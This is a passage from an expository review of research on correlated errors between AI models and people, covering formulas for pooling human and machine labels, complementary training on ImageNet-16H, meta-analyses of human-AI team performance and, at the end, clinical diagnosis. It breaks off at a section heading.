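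Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They used a version of error consistency that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model assigned to each option. Similarity was only slightly higher on difficult questions, so these didn't seem to be the main source of the shared errors.

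Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 of 100 questions. Those questions hardly matter for a model marked wrong on 40, but they could be most of the errors of a model marked wrong on 5. Other good models would be marked wrong on them too, for giving the same correct answer. But such mistakes don't always matter much. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found correlations of about 0.65 between their errors, using measures that limit the influence of extreme questions. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the average errors only slightly.

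A newer comparison gives lower figures but uses a stricter baseline. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. They estimated how many errors two models would share by chance from how often the other 36 chose the same wrong answer as each other. A pair's shared errors exceeded chance by about 9% to 17% of the possible excess, depending on how similar the two models were. But this baseline counts shared errors as chance when models in general tend to choose the same tempting wrong answer, and those errors also matter to someone who wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

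Tieman and Markou also found a way to choose models that share fewer errors. They took two models' answers to open-ended questions and compressed them together, as one would compress computer files. Answers with similar patterns take up less space when compressed this way. After adjusting for how often each character occurred, they found that the pairs of models with the least similar patterns had about half as much excess error agreement as the most similar pairs. Differences in the answers' meaning predicted this agreement much less well.

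Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but this is weak evidence of what the models knew, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

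*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) explains mathematically why such gains run out. If the models share a difficulty, more votes can't remove the uncertainty it causes, and a weaker model with different errors may add more than another strong one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges, which score other models' answers, also share errors. The largest source of shared error was that some items were hard for most judges, which accounted for 29% of the variation in their errors.

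Shared errors also distort the judges' scores. If a judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is marking, it will mark that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges gave inflated scores to models less accurate than the judges themselves, especially models from the same company. In one example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model to be right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67%. When all the questions were multiple-choice, with known answers, the Llama model scored higher, at 51% against 41%.

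### A person or a second model as the check

A less accurate person can find more of a model's errors than a second model can. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. A second model also gets 20 wrong, 14 of them the same questions, so it correctly answers only 6 of the questions the first model missed. A person who gets 30 wrong, but whose errors are independent of the first model's, would correctly answer 14 of those 20. The person would also be wrong on 24 of the questions the first model got right, compared with 6 for the second model, so someone would have to sort out many more false alarms.

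Forecasting provides some evidence that people's errors are more independent than models' errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figures come from other research that used different questions. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes everyone who thought it unlikely wrong in the same direction.

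Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) compared people and models on the same task in *Can You Trust What You See?*, though the task involved pictures. They asked 136 people and four models whether images of the kind used as legal evidence, such as damaged cars or spoiled food, were real photographs or AI-generated. Correlations in correctness were between 0.66 and 0.84 for pairs of models, but only between 0.26 and 0.34 for models and people. The models never called a real photograph fake, but they detected only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the best image generators. People did no better than chance on that generator's pictures, so their relative independence from the models was of little use there.

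On reasoning questions, people's errors seem less independent of a model's than in the invented example. In Arthur's experiment, people were right on 48% of the questions DeepSeek-R1 missed. If their errors had been unrelated to the model's, they would have been right on 79%. To say whether a person or a second model is the better check, we would need to know how often a second model was right on those questions.

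A person also stops being an independent check if they ask a model before answering. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts did move towards what the models predicted, but Spiro found no clear effect of the models after accounting for human and model forecasts both moving towards the truth. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one Spiro estimated, and Metaculus users were much better forecasters than the models. People with less skill at a task may be more inclined to adopt a model's answers, including its errors.

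## Pooling human and machine labels by formula

Researchers can keep a person's answer independent of a model's by collecting the two separately and merging them with a formula. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested such a formula on pictures that both people and neural networks had labelled. Because both saw the same pictures, the study is a good test of capability asymmetry.

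### The noisy photographs

The researchers took 1,200 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories, such as chair, knife, boat and bear. They made 4,800 pictures by distorting each photograph at four levels of phase noise, which shifts the patterns of light and dark that make up a picture. Each of 145 participants chose a category for 200 pictures and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They produced 28,997 labels, at least six per picture. Other researchers have since reused the dataset under the name ImageNet-16H.

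The machine labels came from five convolutional networks, including AlexNet and VGG-19. The researchers tested four versions of each, ranging from one with no training on noisy pictures to one trained on them for ten passes. Some versions of the better networks were more accurate than people on the noisiest pictures.

Some pictures were hard only for people or only for the networks. In one group of pictures, at most one of six people was right and all six had low confidence, but at least four of the five networks were right. In another, all six people were right and very confident, but at most one network was right.

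The formula combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each. The researchers wanted to know whether pairing a person with a network helps more than pairing two of the same kind.

### Two judges with partly shared noise

In the statistical model behind the formula, each judge has a hidden score for every category. The correct category tends to score highest, but noise can push a wrong one above it. Some noise affects both judges. For example, a distortion that makes a dog look like a bear may raise both judges' scores for "bear", and then the second judge only confirms the first one's error. Noise that affects only one judge partly cancels out when the formula combines the scores.

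In symbols, the correct category's score has an average of $a$, which measures the judge's skill, and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, which measures the noise. We can set the average score of the wrong categories to zero, since only the difference matters. The latent correlation $\rho$ is the correlation between the two judges' noise on the same category. For a human $H$ and a machine $M$ with equally large noise, the scores $\lambda$ of the correct category follow

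$$\begin{pmatrix}\lambda_H\\ \lambda_M\end{pmatrix}\sim N\left(\begin{pmatrix}a_H\\ a_M\end{pmatrix},\;\sigma^2\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\ \rho&1\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

A network outputs a probability for each of the 16 categories, so its scores are known. A person gives only one category and a confidence rating, so the method has to infer the person's scores. The method estimates skill, noise and correlation from pictures with known answers, then calculates the most probable category for each new picture.

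The latent correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. These figures are for the least noisy pictures and for networks that had gone through the noisy training pictures once. They agree with the research on error consistency, which also found that people's errors were more like other people's than like a network's.

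### Equally skilled judges

Suppose that both judges have a skill of $a/\sigma = 1$. If we average their scores, the correct category's average stays at $a$, but the variance of the noise falls from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$. The pair's skill relative to its noise is therefore

$$r = \frac{a}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}.$$

The pair is right when the correct category scores higher than all the others. With $L$ categories, the probability of this is

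$$A = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Phi(x)^{L-1}\,\phi(x-r)\,dx,$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. Accuracy always rises with $r$, so it is enough to compare pairs by $r$. With only two categories, the integral simplifies to $\Phi(r/\sqrt{2})$.

| Judges, each with skill 1 | Latent correlation | $r$ | Accuracy with two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | none | 1.00 | 76.0% |
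| Two people or two networks | 0.7 | 1.08 | 77.8% |
| A person and a network | 0.4 | 1.20 | 80.1% |

The mixed pair wins although its members are no better than the others, because they share less noise.

### When one judge is much better

If the judges differ in skill, the best formula gives more weight to the better one, and the mixed pair has

$$r_{HM} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{a_H^2 + a_M^2 - 2\rho_{HM}\,a_H a_M}{1-\rho_{HM}^2}}.$$

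A mixed pair beats both kinds of same-type pair when $r_{HM} > \max(r_{HH}, r_{MM})$. Suppose the person's skill is still 1 but each network's is 1.5. With the same correlations as before, $r$ is 1.56 for the mixed pair and 1.63 for two networks, so adding a second network is better than adding a person. The mixed pair wins only if the better judge's skill is less than about 1.27 times the other's. If people and networks shared no noise, this limit would rise to about 2.4.

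Steyvers and colleagues compared their condition with results from 320 combinations of networks, noise levels and amounts of training. They found that people and networks had to perform at similar levels for the mixed pair to do best. AlexNet was often too weak, and a person paired with it did not always beat two people. Within this range, a network that is less accurate than a person can help that person more than a second person would, and adding a person can improve the results of networks that are all more accurate than that person.

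Complementary team performance only requires a mixed pair to beat each of its own members. Whether it also beats a pair of humans and a pair of networks is a different test. In the example with the stronger network, the mixed pair passes the first test but fails the second. With two categories, the network alone would be right 85.6% of the time, the mixed pair 86.5% and two networks 87.5%. A hospital that already has a doctor and a program needs to know whether to use both, but one deciding what to add to its program should also consider a second program.

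The formula for $r_{HM}$ also shows how much the weaker judge contributes. If the network is the better judge, the gain over the network alone is

$$r_{HM}^2 - \frac{a_M^2}{\sigma^2} = \frac{(a_H - \rho_{HM}\,a_M)^2}{\sigma^2(1-\rho_{HM}^2)}.$$

Pooling with the best formula can't do harm, and it gains nothing only when the ratio of the person's skill to the network's equals their correlation. At a correlation of 0.4, a person with 40% of the network's skill would add nothing. If the person had even less skill, their high scores for a category would mainly reveal the noise that both judges share, so the best formula would count those scores against the category. Doing this in practice would be justified only with a very reliable estimate of the correlation.

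### Ignoring what the judges share

Simpler formulas leave the correlation out. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) uses a table of how often a person gives each answer for each true category. If $f_y$ is the network's probability for category $y$ and $c_{y,h}$ is how often the person answers $h$ when $y$ is correct, the pooled probability is

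$$p(y \mid h, f) = \frac{c_{y,h}\,f_y}{\sum_{y'} c_{y',h}\,f_{y'}}.$$

Suppose a network gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, and the person answers "dog". This person has said "dog" for 90% of dogs and 10% of cats. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for "dog" and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for "cat", so the pooled probability of a dog is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or 86%.

The calculation is correct only if the two judges err independently within each category. If the same blur makes a cat look like a dog to both of them, the formula counts the blur as evidence twice. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) found signs of this on ImageNet-16H. They made VGG-19 more or less confident and pooled each version with human labels. The best-calibrated version never gave the best pooled answers, although we would expect it to.

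They also tested the formula on skin lesions, with a second program standing in for the person. When that program saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, while the network saw only the image, the best-calibrated network did give the best pooled answers. Ignoring the correlation is therefore safer when the judges have different information than when they look at the same picture, which is the case this dataset was meant to test.

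*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much overlap one can safely ignore. In its model, a person and an AI estimate a number from pieces of evidence, and the person already knows some of the AI's evidence. In the example below, each judge's evidence is as informative as what everyone knew beforehand, so either judge alone has an average squared error of 0.500.

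| Share of the AI's evidence that the person already has | Pooled error, allowing for the overlap | Pooled error, ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.444 | 0.467 |
| 80% | 0.474 | 0.511 |

Pooling that allows for the overlap always helps. Pooling that ignores it helps here only if the overlap is below 75%, and otherwise does worse than either judge alone. In general, a gain over both judges is possible only if the overlap $\lambda$ satisfies

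$$\lambda < \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\tau_H}{2(\tau_0+\tau_H)},$$

where $\tau_H$ is the precision of the person's evidence (one divided by its variance) and $\tau_0$ that of the earlier knowledge. The AI must also be neither too weak nor too strong. Amin and colleagues had in mind people who take an AI's advice without noticing the overlap, but a formula that assumes independence makes the same mistake. The exact limit depends on normally distributed errors and on knowing how precise each judge is.

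### Is there a limit on shared errors?

Guo and colleagues argue that above a certain error correlation, no rule that uses only two judges' answers and confidence can beat the better judge. They calculate this correlation from which items each judge gets wrong, and it equals kappa when the judges are equally accurate. It is therefore not directly comparable with the latent correlations of 0.4 and 0.7.

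They tested the idea on 4,000 pairs of people and networks from ImageNet-16H, with a predicted limit of 0.19 for 16 categories. The 2,153 pairs below the limit beat their better judge by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The 1,847 pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which could have been chance. Gains were also larger when the two judges differed more in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

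There is probably no exact error correlation at which pooling stops helping. For yes-or-no questions, Guo and colleagues say that two judges who are each right 80% of the time can gain only if their error correlation is below 0.8. But they derived this approximation for judges who are barely better than chance. At 80% accuracy, their formula actually gives a limit of 3.2, which rules out nothing because a correlation can't exceed 1. In Steyvers and colleagues' model, two equally skilled judges gain at least a little from pooling at any correlation below 1. The test on ImageNet-16H is better evidence for gains shrinking as judges share more errors than for a cutoff beyond which gains are impossible. The proposed limit also doesn't apply to judges who discuss a case and arrive at a new answer.

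### When nobody knows how good the AI is

A scientist can easily ask a language model to predict the results of a hundred experiments, but has to run the experiments to find out how good the predictions are. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider whether a formula for pooling human and machine predictions can guarantee a gain before the experiments are run.

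In their main model, the person's forecast $\phi_H$ and the AI's forecast $\phi_{AI}$ both depend on the truth $\theta$, with normally distributed errors. The person knows how good their own forecasts are and how closely the AI's forecasts follow them. How closely the AI follows the truth is uncertain, but the person assumes that its covariance with the truth (a measure of how much they vary together) is at least some positive number $\delta$. The formula adds a fixed share $b$ of the AI's forecast to the person's:

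$$d = \phi_H + b\,\phi_{AI}.$$

If the two judges' errors are negatively correlated or uncorrelated, some choice of $b$ will always reduce the person's average squared error. With a negative correlation, the judges tend to err in opposite directions, as in the house-price example.

With positively correlated errors, there is a guaranteed gain only if

$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H)},$$

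where $\gamma$ is the largest possible covariance of the errors. The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is just noise, so a better forecaster can tolerate less shared error. In this model, the condition amounts to requiring that the AI's forecasts vary more closely with the truth than with the person's forecasts, even in the worst case.

Suppose half the variation in the person's forecasts is noise and $\delta$ is 0.4, so the limit on $\gamma$ is 0.2. If the person's squared error is 0.5 and the AI's forecasts have a variance of 1, the guaranteed reduction in squared error is $(0.2-\gamma)^2$. That is 8% of the person's squared error when $\gamma$ is zero, but 2% when $\gamma$ is 0.1. If $\gamma$ is above 0.2, pooling might still help, but the person couldn't be sure that it would.

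Byun and Wilder extend the guarantee for negatively correlated errors to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment. They also extend it to errors that are not normally distributed, if the AI's forecast rises with the truth at some minimum rate and the AI's expected error doesn't rise with the person's. However, all these guarantees compare the result with the person alone, so the pooled forecast could still be worse than the AI's own.

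### The forecasting test

Byun and Wilder tested whether real errors meet these conditions by comparing human forecasts with those of two OpenAI models. GPT-5 answered 181 questions about future events from ForecastBench, and the researchers had 7,383 human forecasts for the same questions. GPT-5-mini predicted the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The researchers also tried various instructions meant to make the models' errors less like people's. One, called "contrarian," told the model to give an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters.

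| Test and instruction | Error correlation with people | Human error after calibration | Pooled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, ordinary | 0.963 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.498 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| Survey experiments, ordinary | 0.216 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
| Survey experiments, contrarian | −0.338 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

Of the 12 combinations of test and instruction, only the contrarian instruction on the survey experiments produced a negative correlation. Pooling reduced the error there by 6.5%. The instruction raised the squared error of GPT-5-mini's own forecasts from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but made them more useful for pooling.

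The ForecastBench correlation of 0.963 is probably not a good measure of how alike people and models are. Before calibration, people had an average squared error of 0.514 and GPT-5 had one of 0.451, while answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25 or better. The contrarian instruction, which asked for unreasonable forecasts, reduced GPT-5's error to 0.216. These results suggest a problem with the questions or the scoring that affected both people and the model. The survey results look more trustworthy, and the shared error in them was modest.

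### What pooling needs in practice

For pooling, the judges must answer without seeing each other's answers. If people see the AI's answer first, as they do when they make the final choice themselves, the correlation measured in an earlier test no longer applies. Adding more people also provides less new information than it would if their errors were unrelated. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) uses such correlations to decide whether to ask for another opinion. On ImageNet-16H, another picture dataset and two medical tasks, its method needed far fewer human answers than other methods while keeping accuracy high.

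The judges' confidence also has to be informative. Steyvers and colleagues measured how accurate human-machine pairs were when the formula had more or less information.

| Information used | Least noisy pictures | Noisiest pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Labels and human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Labels and network confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Labels and both kinds of confidence | 92.7% | 72.2% |
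| All of these and typical errors for each category | 93.3% | 74.8% |

Confidence mattered most on the noisiest pictures. The network's confidence was more useful than the person's, probably because it covered all 16 categories, but even the person's rating of low, medium or high helped. Using confidence may work less well with chatbots, since Guo and colleagues warn that some language models almost never express low confidence.

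Finally, pooling by formula requires knowing how accurate the judges were on similar cases. Steyvers and colleagues had the correct answers for three quarters of the pictures when they tested their formula on the rest. Accuracy on other kinds of cases can be a poor guide. Byun and Wilder fitted a pooling formula to survey experiments on all topics but one, then tested it on the remaining topic. When that topic was immigration attitudes, the squared error was about six times that of a formula fitted to the same topic (0.00294 against 0.00047), though on several other topics the two errors were similar.

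Whether pooling helps also depends on who decided which past answers were correct. *BayesJudge* (2026) pools people's and language models' ratings of written summaries. When experts' ratings were the standard, the pooled answers were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the models alone and 43.7% for the people alone. Pooling did worse than the human ratings alone when the standard was the ratings of crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks).

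## Deciding with advice from an AI trained to err differently

Pooling by formula requires the person and the AI to answer separately, but in most workplaces a person sees an AI's advice and then decides. Hemmer and colleagues tested whether people in this position do better when the AI's errors differ more from their own. They varied this capability asymmetry directly by comparing two networks that were equally accurate on the test pictures but wrong on different ones.

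### Training a network on what people find hard

Both networks labelled noisy photographs from ImageNet-16H, the dataset Steyvers and colleagues had built to test their formula. The researchers took two copies of DenseNet161, a convolutional network already trained on ordinary photographs, and trained both further on 60% of 1,200 noisy ones. They gave the ordinary AI only the correct labels, and gave the complementary AI one person's answer to each picture as well.

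The human answers show which pictures people get right without help. Training can then allow errors on those pictures in exchange for fewer errors on the ones people get wrong. Lake and Baroni did the opposite when they trained their network to imitate human errors.

A simplified version shows what changes. Let $h_i$ be the share of people who get picture $i$ wrong, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. Ordinary training tries to make the average of $m_i$ small. If people always picked the right answer when either judge had it, the team's average error would be

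$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\, m_i,$$

so training for the team would try to make this small instead. A network's error on a picture that 80% of people get wrong then counts eight times as much as an error on one that 10% get wrong.

### What people did with the advice

The 144 participants each labelled 15 pictures, choosing from 16 categories. For each picture, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. The ordinary AI advised 76 participants and the complementary AI advised 68. Each AI was wrong on 4 of the 15 pictures (26.66%). Hemmer and colleagues didn't show how confident the AI was, because this would have been another difference between the two networks, and they didn't reveal the correct answers during the task.

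Working alone, people in both groups were wrong on about 30% of the pictures. With advice, their error rate fell to 24.7% in the group with the ordinary AI and 14.6% in the group with the complementary AI. Both groups therefore achieved complementary team performance, though the group with the ordinary AI did so only narrowly.

The published averages also show what went wrong when a team failed. The table converts them into numbers of pictures per participant, assuming that everyone's final answer was either their own or the AI's. Over-reliance means switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer when the AI's was right.

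| Pictures out of 15, average participant | Ordinary AI | Complementary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong at first | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Only the AI wrong at first | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Errors from over-reliance | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Only the person wrong at first | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Errors from under-reliance | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Final errors | 3.7 | 2.2 |

The second row shows the inherent potential, meaning the AI errors that the person could correct. It was almost four times as large with the complementary AI, and participants also realised more of it, 89% compared with 58%. The higher share makes sense because the complementary AI's four errors were on pictures that nearly everyone got right, and someone who clearly sees a boat has little reason to accept the answer "bear".

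But participants also rejected more good advice. They kept their own wrong answer in about 36% of the cases where the complementary AI could have corrected it, compared with 18% for the ordinary AI. Hemmer and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off, because an AI that fails on easy pictures may lose people's trust on the hard ones, where they need its help.

Together, these figures mean that when exactly one judge was right, participants ended up with the right answer 72% of the time with the ordinary AI and 76% with the complementary one, so they were only slightly better at choosing. Most of the gain came from having far fewer pictures on which neither judge was right, as the first row of the table shows.

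### Fifteen selected pictures

The researchers selected the 15 pictures from a test set so that the two networks had the same accuracy on them and their errors didn't overlap. On the whole test set, the complementary AI was wrong on 33.75% of pictures and the ordinary AI on 26.66%.

The selection also made the contrast between the two AIs unusually large. The averages imply an error consistency (kappa) with people of about 0.60 for the ordinary AI and −0.30 for the complementary one. In the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, most networks had values between about 0.15 and 0.3 on distorted pictures. The ordinary AI therefore shared far more errors with people than usual, and the complementary AI shared fewer than expected by chance.

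For these reasons, the result is good evidence that people can use a large difference between their own abilities and an AI's, but not that this training method produces a better adviser for ordinary use. To show that it does, the researchers would have had to test both networks on randomly chosen pictures, where the complementary AI's lower accuracy would have counted against it. Having 144 participants doesn't solve this problem, because each network's errors still came from only four pictures.

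Hemmer and colleagues' other experiment, on house prices, tested information asymmetry. They trained a model to predict the price of a house from its address, size and number of rooms. All 101 participants saw the same facts, but 48 of them also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have. For 15 houses, this time drawn at random, the AI was off by an average of $163,080. People alone were off by $251,282 without photographs and $200,510 with them. After seeing the AI's estimate, they were off by $160,095 without photographs and $148,009 with them, and only the group with photographs was clearly more accurate than the AI. The photographs increased the potential gain from combining the two judgements, and participants also realised more of that potential (45% compared with 34%). This advantage might disappear if a newer model could also use the photographs.

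### Accuracy and usefulness to a partner

The complementary AI's lower accuracy on the full test set illustrates a more general trade-off. A network with limited capacity and few training pictures can't get everything right, so improving it where people are weak may make it worse where they are strong. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well people choose between the two answers. If both judges are wrong on a share $B$ of items, exactly one is wrong on a share $D$, and people pick the right answer in a share $s$ of those disagreements, the team's error rate is

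$$B + (1-s)\,D.$$

Complementary training makes $B$ smaller but usually makes $D$ larger. Suppose there are 80 easy pictures, which people get wrong 10% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which they get wrong 80% of the time. An accurate network gets 10 easy and 10 hard pictures wrong. A complementary network gets 25 easy and 3 hard pictures wrong, so it makes 28 errors instead of 20.

| Disagreements in which people pick the right answer | Team errors with the accurate network | Team errors with the complementary network |
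|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 11.6 | 9.1 |
| 75% | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 60% | 19.4 | 21.8 |

In this invented example, the complementary network is the better partner only if people choose correctly in more than about 75% of disagreements. Participants in the picture experiment were close to that figure. The trade-off matters less as models improve, because a network that is almost never wrong has few errors to move from one kind of picture to another.

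Including the person in the training objective is one way to manage the trade-off. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) considers people who either accept an AI's recommendation or solve the task themselves. It trains models for the team's expected result, accounting for the person's skill and how serious mistakes are, and finds improvements on several real datasets. It also argues that predictable performance can be worth a slight loss of accuracy, since people need to know when to accept the advice. The complementary AI had a similar advantage because its errors were easy to spot.

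People may also want an AI to agree with them, at least on cases where they feel competent. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) treats agreement and complementarity as separate goals for different cases. People make mistakes even on cases where the AI should agree with them, so a model that agrees fully has to copy those mistakes and be less accurate. The paper proves that no single model can be best at both goals when people are sometimes wrong and the best model for one goal differs from the best model for the other. It therefore proposes combining several models in an ensemble instead of using one compromise model.

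Psychology gives another reason for caution about making an AI as different from people as possible. Steyvers and Kumar (2023) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that some variety in how members think helps human teams, but researchers suspect that too much variety makes communication harder. Similarly, people may not find an AI's advice useful if it is too different from their own judgement.

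### The wider record

Most experiments have had worse results than these two. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results measured in different units, the researchers expressed each one as Hedges' g, which is the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation.

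Across 370 such results, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. How they compared with the better judge varied greatly with the task and with whether that judge was the person or the AI.

| Type of result | Team compared with the better judge (g) |
|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
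| Creating content, such as text or images | 0.19 |
| People better than the AI | 0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creating content and choosing between options was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that creative work often combines an idea, which a person may supply, with routine filling-in, which an AI can do. With decisions, the person and the AI usually each do the whole task, and one answer has to be chosen.

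A study by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, illustrates the difference between the last two rows. It used the same design for two tasks, and the AI was 73% accurate on both. When asked which hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

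The researchers' explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation may be that people mostly keep their own answers and take the AI's only when unsure. They would then do better when they are more accurate than the AI, even if they are no better at judging when to trust it. In Hemmer and colleagues' picture experiment, the AI was slightly more accurate than people, which is usually unfavourable, but both teams still beat it. The small difference in accuracy may have helped.

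There were signs of improvement by the end of the period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss reappears in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer review by the same researchers of generative AI, which produces text and images. For this review, AI agents searched for papers, decided which ones to include and extracted the figures. The October 2026 data contain 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review.

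People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better judge (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most studies didn't measure the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the gap to −0.20, so it isn't clear that teams have become worse since 2024. The review included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models much weaker than those of late 2026.

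The newer review found better results when people and the AI did different parts of a task. This is plausible, since nobody then has to choose between two complete answers. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also treat the new finding as exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

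### Why people accept bad advice and reject good advice

A team can fail because neither judge has the right answer or because the person chooses badly. Steyvers and Kumar suggest separating the two causes by comparing people's final decisions with a statistical combination of the independent answers. If that combination also fails to beat the better judge, there was probably nothing to gain from combining the answers. For the picture experiment, the table is enough to separate the causes. With the ordinary AI, about four fifths of the final errors were on pictures that both judges had got wrong, whereas with the complementary AI almost all were on pictures where one judge had been right and the person chose the wrong answer.

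Over-reliance often begins when people treat an AI's suggestion as a strong guideline and stop looking for more evidence. Someone who sees the AI's answer first may put less effort into finding their own. Hemmer and colleagues avoided this by asking for the person's answer first, so over-reliance might be more common in workplaces that show the advice immediately. People may also misjudge their own ability relative to the AI's, and an explanation can mislead them if it is wrong or draws attention away from other information.

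A well-known explanation for under-reliance is algorithm aversion. In earlier experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred human judgement, even though the algorithm did better on average. Steyvers and Kumar think these experiments are a poor guide to how people use advice, because participants chose between human and algorithm only once and didn't learn the result of their choice. In newer experiments with many decisions, people adjusted how much they relied on an AI according to their own confidence, the AI's stated confidence and its overall accuracy. In one of these experiments, their strategy was close to the best possible.

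People can learn how good an AI is without seeing the correct answers, by checking it on cases where they feel sure of their own. This fits the picture experiment, where participants could tell that the complementary AI was wrong on easy pictures but could not tell how good it was on hard ones. Checking the AI this way protected them from its errors, but it could also have led them to reject its best advice, which was on the hard pictures.

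If so, telling people the correct answer after each case should help. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only 10 included groups that received feedback. A typical study had one session with 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on the outcome.

Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. With both explanations and feedback, people and AI together did better on average than the better judge alone (g = 0.30), but with explanations and no feedback they did clearly worse (g = −0.31). This may be why the 2024 review found no overall benefit from explanations. People can't learn which explanations go with correct answers if they never find out which answers were correct. The evidence is still weak, since the gain comes from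 only 24 results and the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern.

### Whether a gain will last

Measuring complementary team performance, like giving feedback, requires knowing the correct answers, so it can only describe past cases. Ferrario and colleagues would therefore treat a past gain as only one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable. They also warn that an average gain can hide losses for particular groups of people.

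Past gains are an especially uncertain guide to future ones when an AI has been trained to complement people, because its training depends on what those people found hard at the time. Hemmer and colleagues recommend checking regularly that the people and the AI still complement each other, since people gain experience and developers update models. For example, doctors might learn to recognise a rare fracture that the AI was trained to find for them. Its help with that fracture would then be less useful, but they would still have to catch the extra errors it makes on easy scans.

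## Diagnosing patients and reading mammograms

Most people in the experiments so far were members of the public doing tasks they had never trained for, with two or 16 possible answers. Doctors train for years, and a diagnosis can have thousands of possible answers. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested whether pooling human and machine answers still helps in this setting.

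The researchers used 2,133 written cases, or vignettes, from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, history and test results. Physicians had entered 40,762 answers, each either a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models from 2023 and 2024 (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Mistral Large, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2 70B) and asked each to rank its five most probable diagnoses. Each physician and model answered without access to the others' answers.

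### From free text to one ranked list

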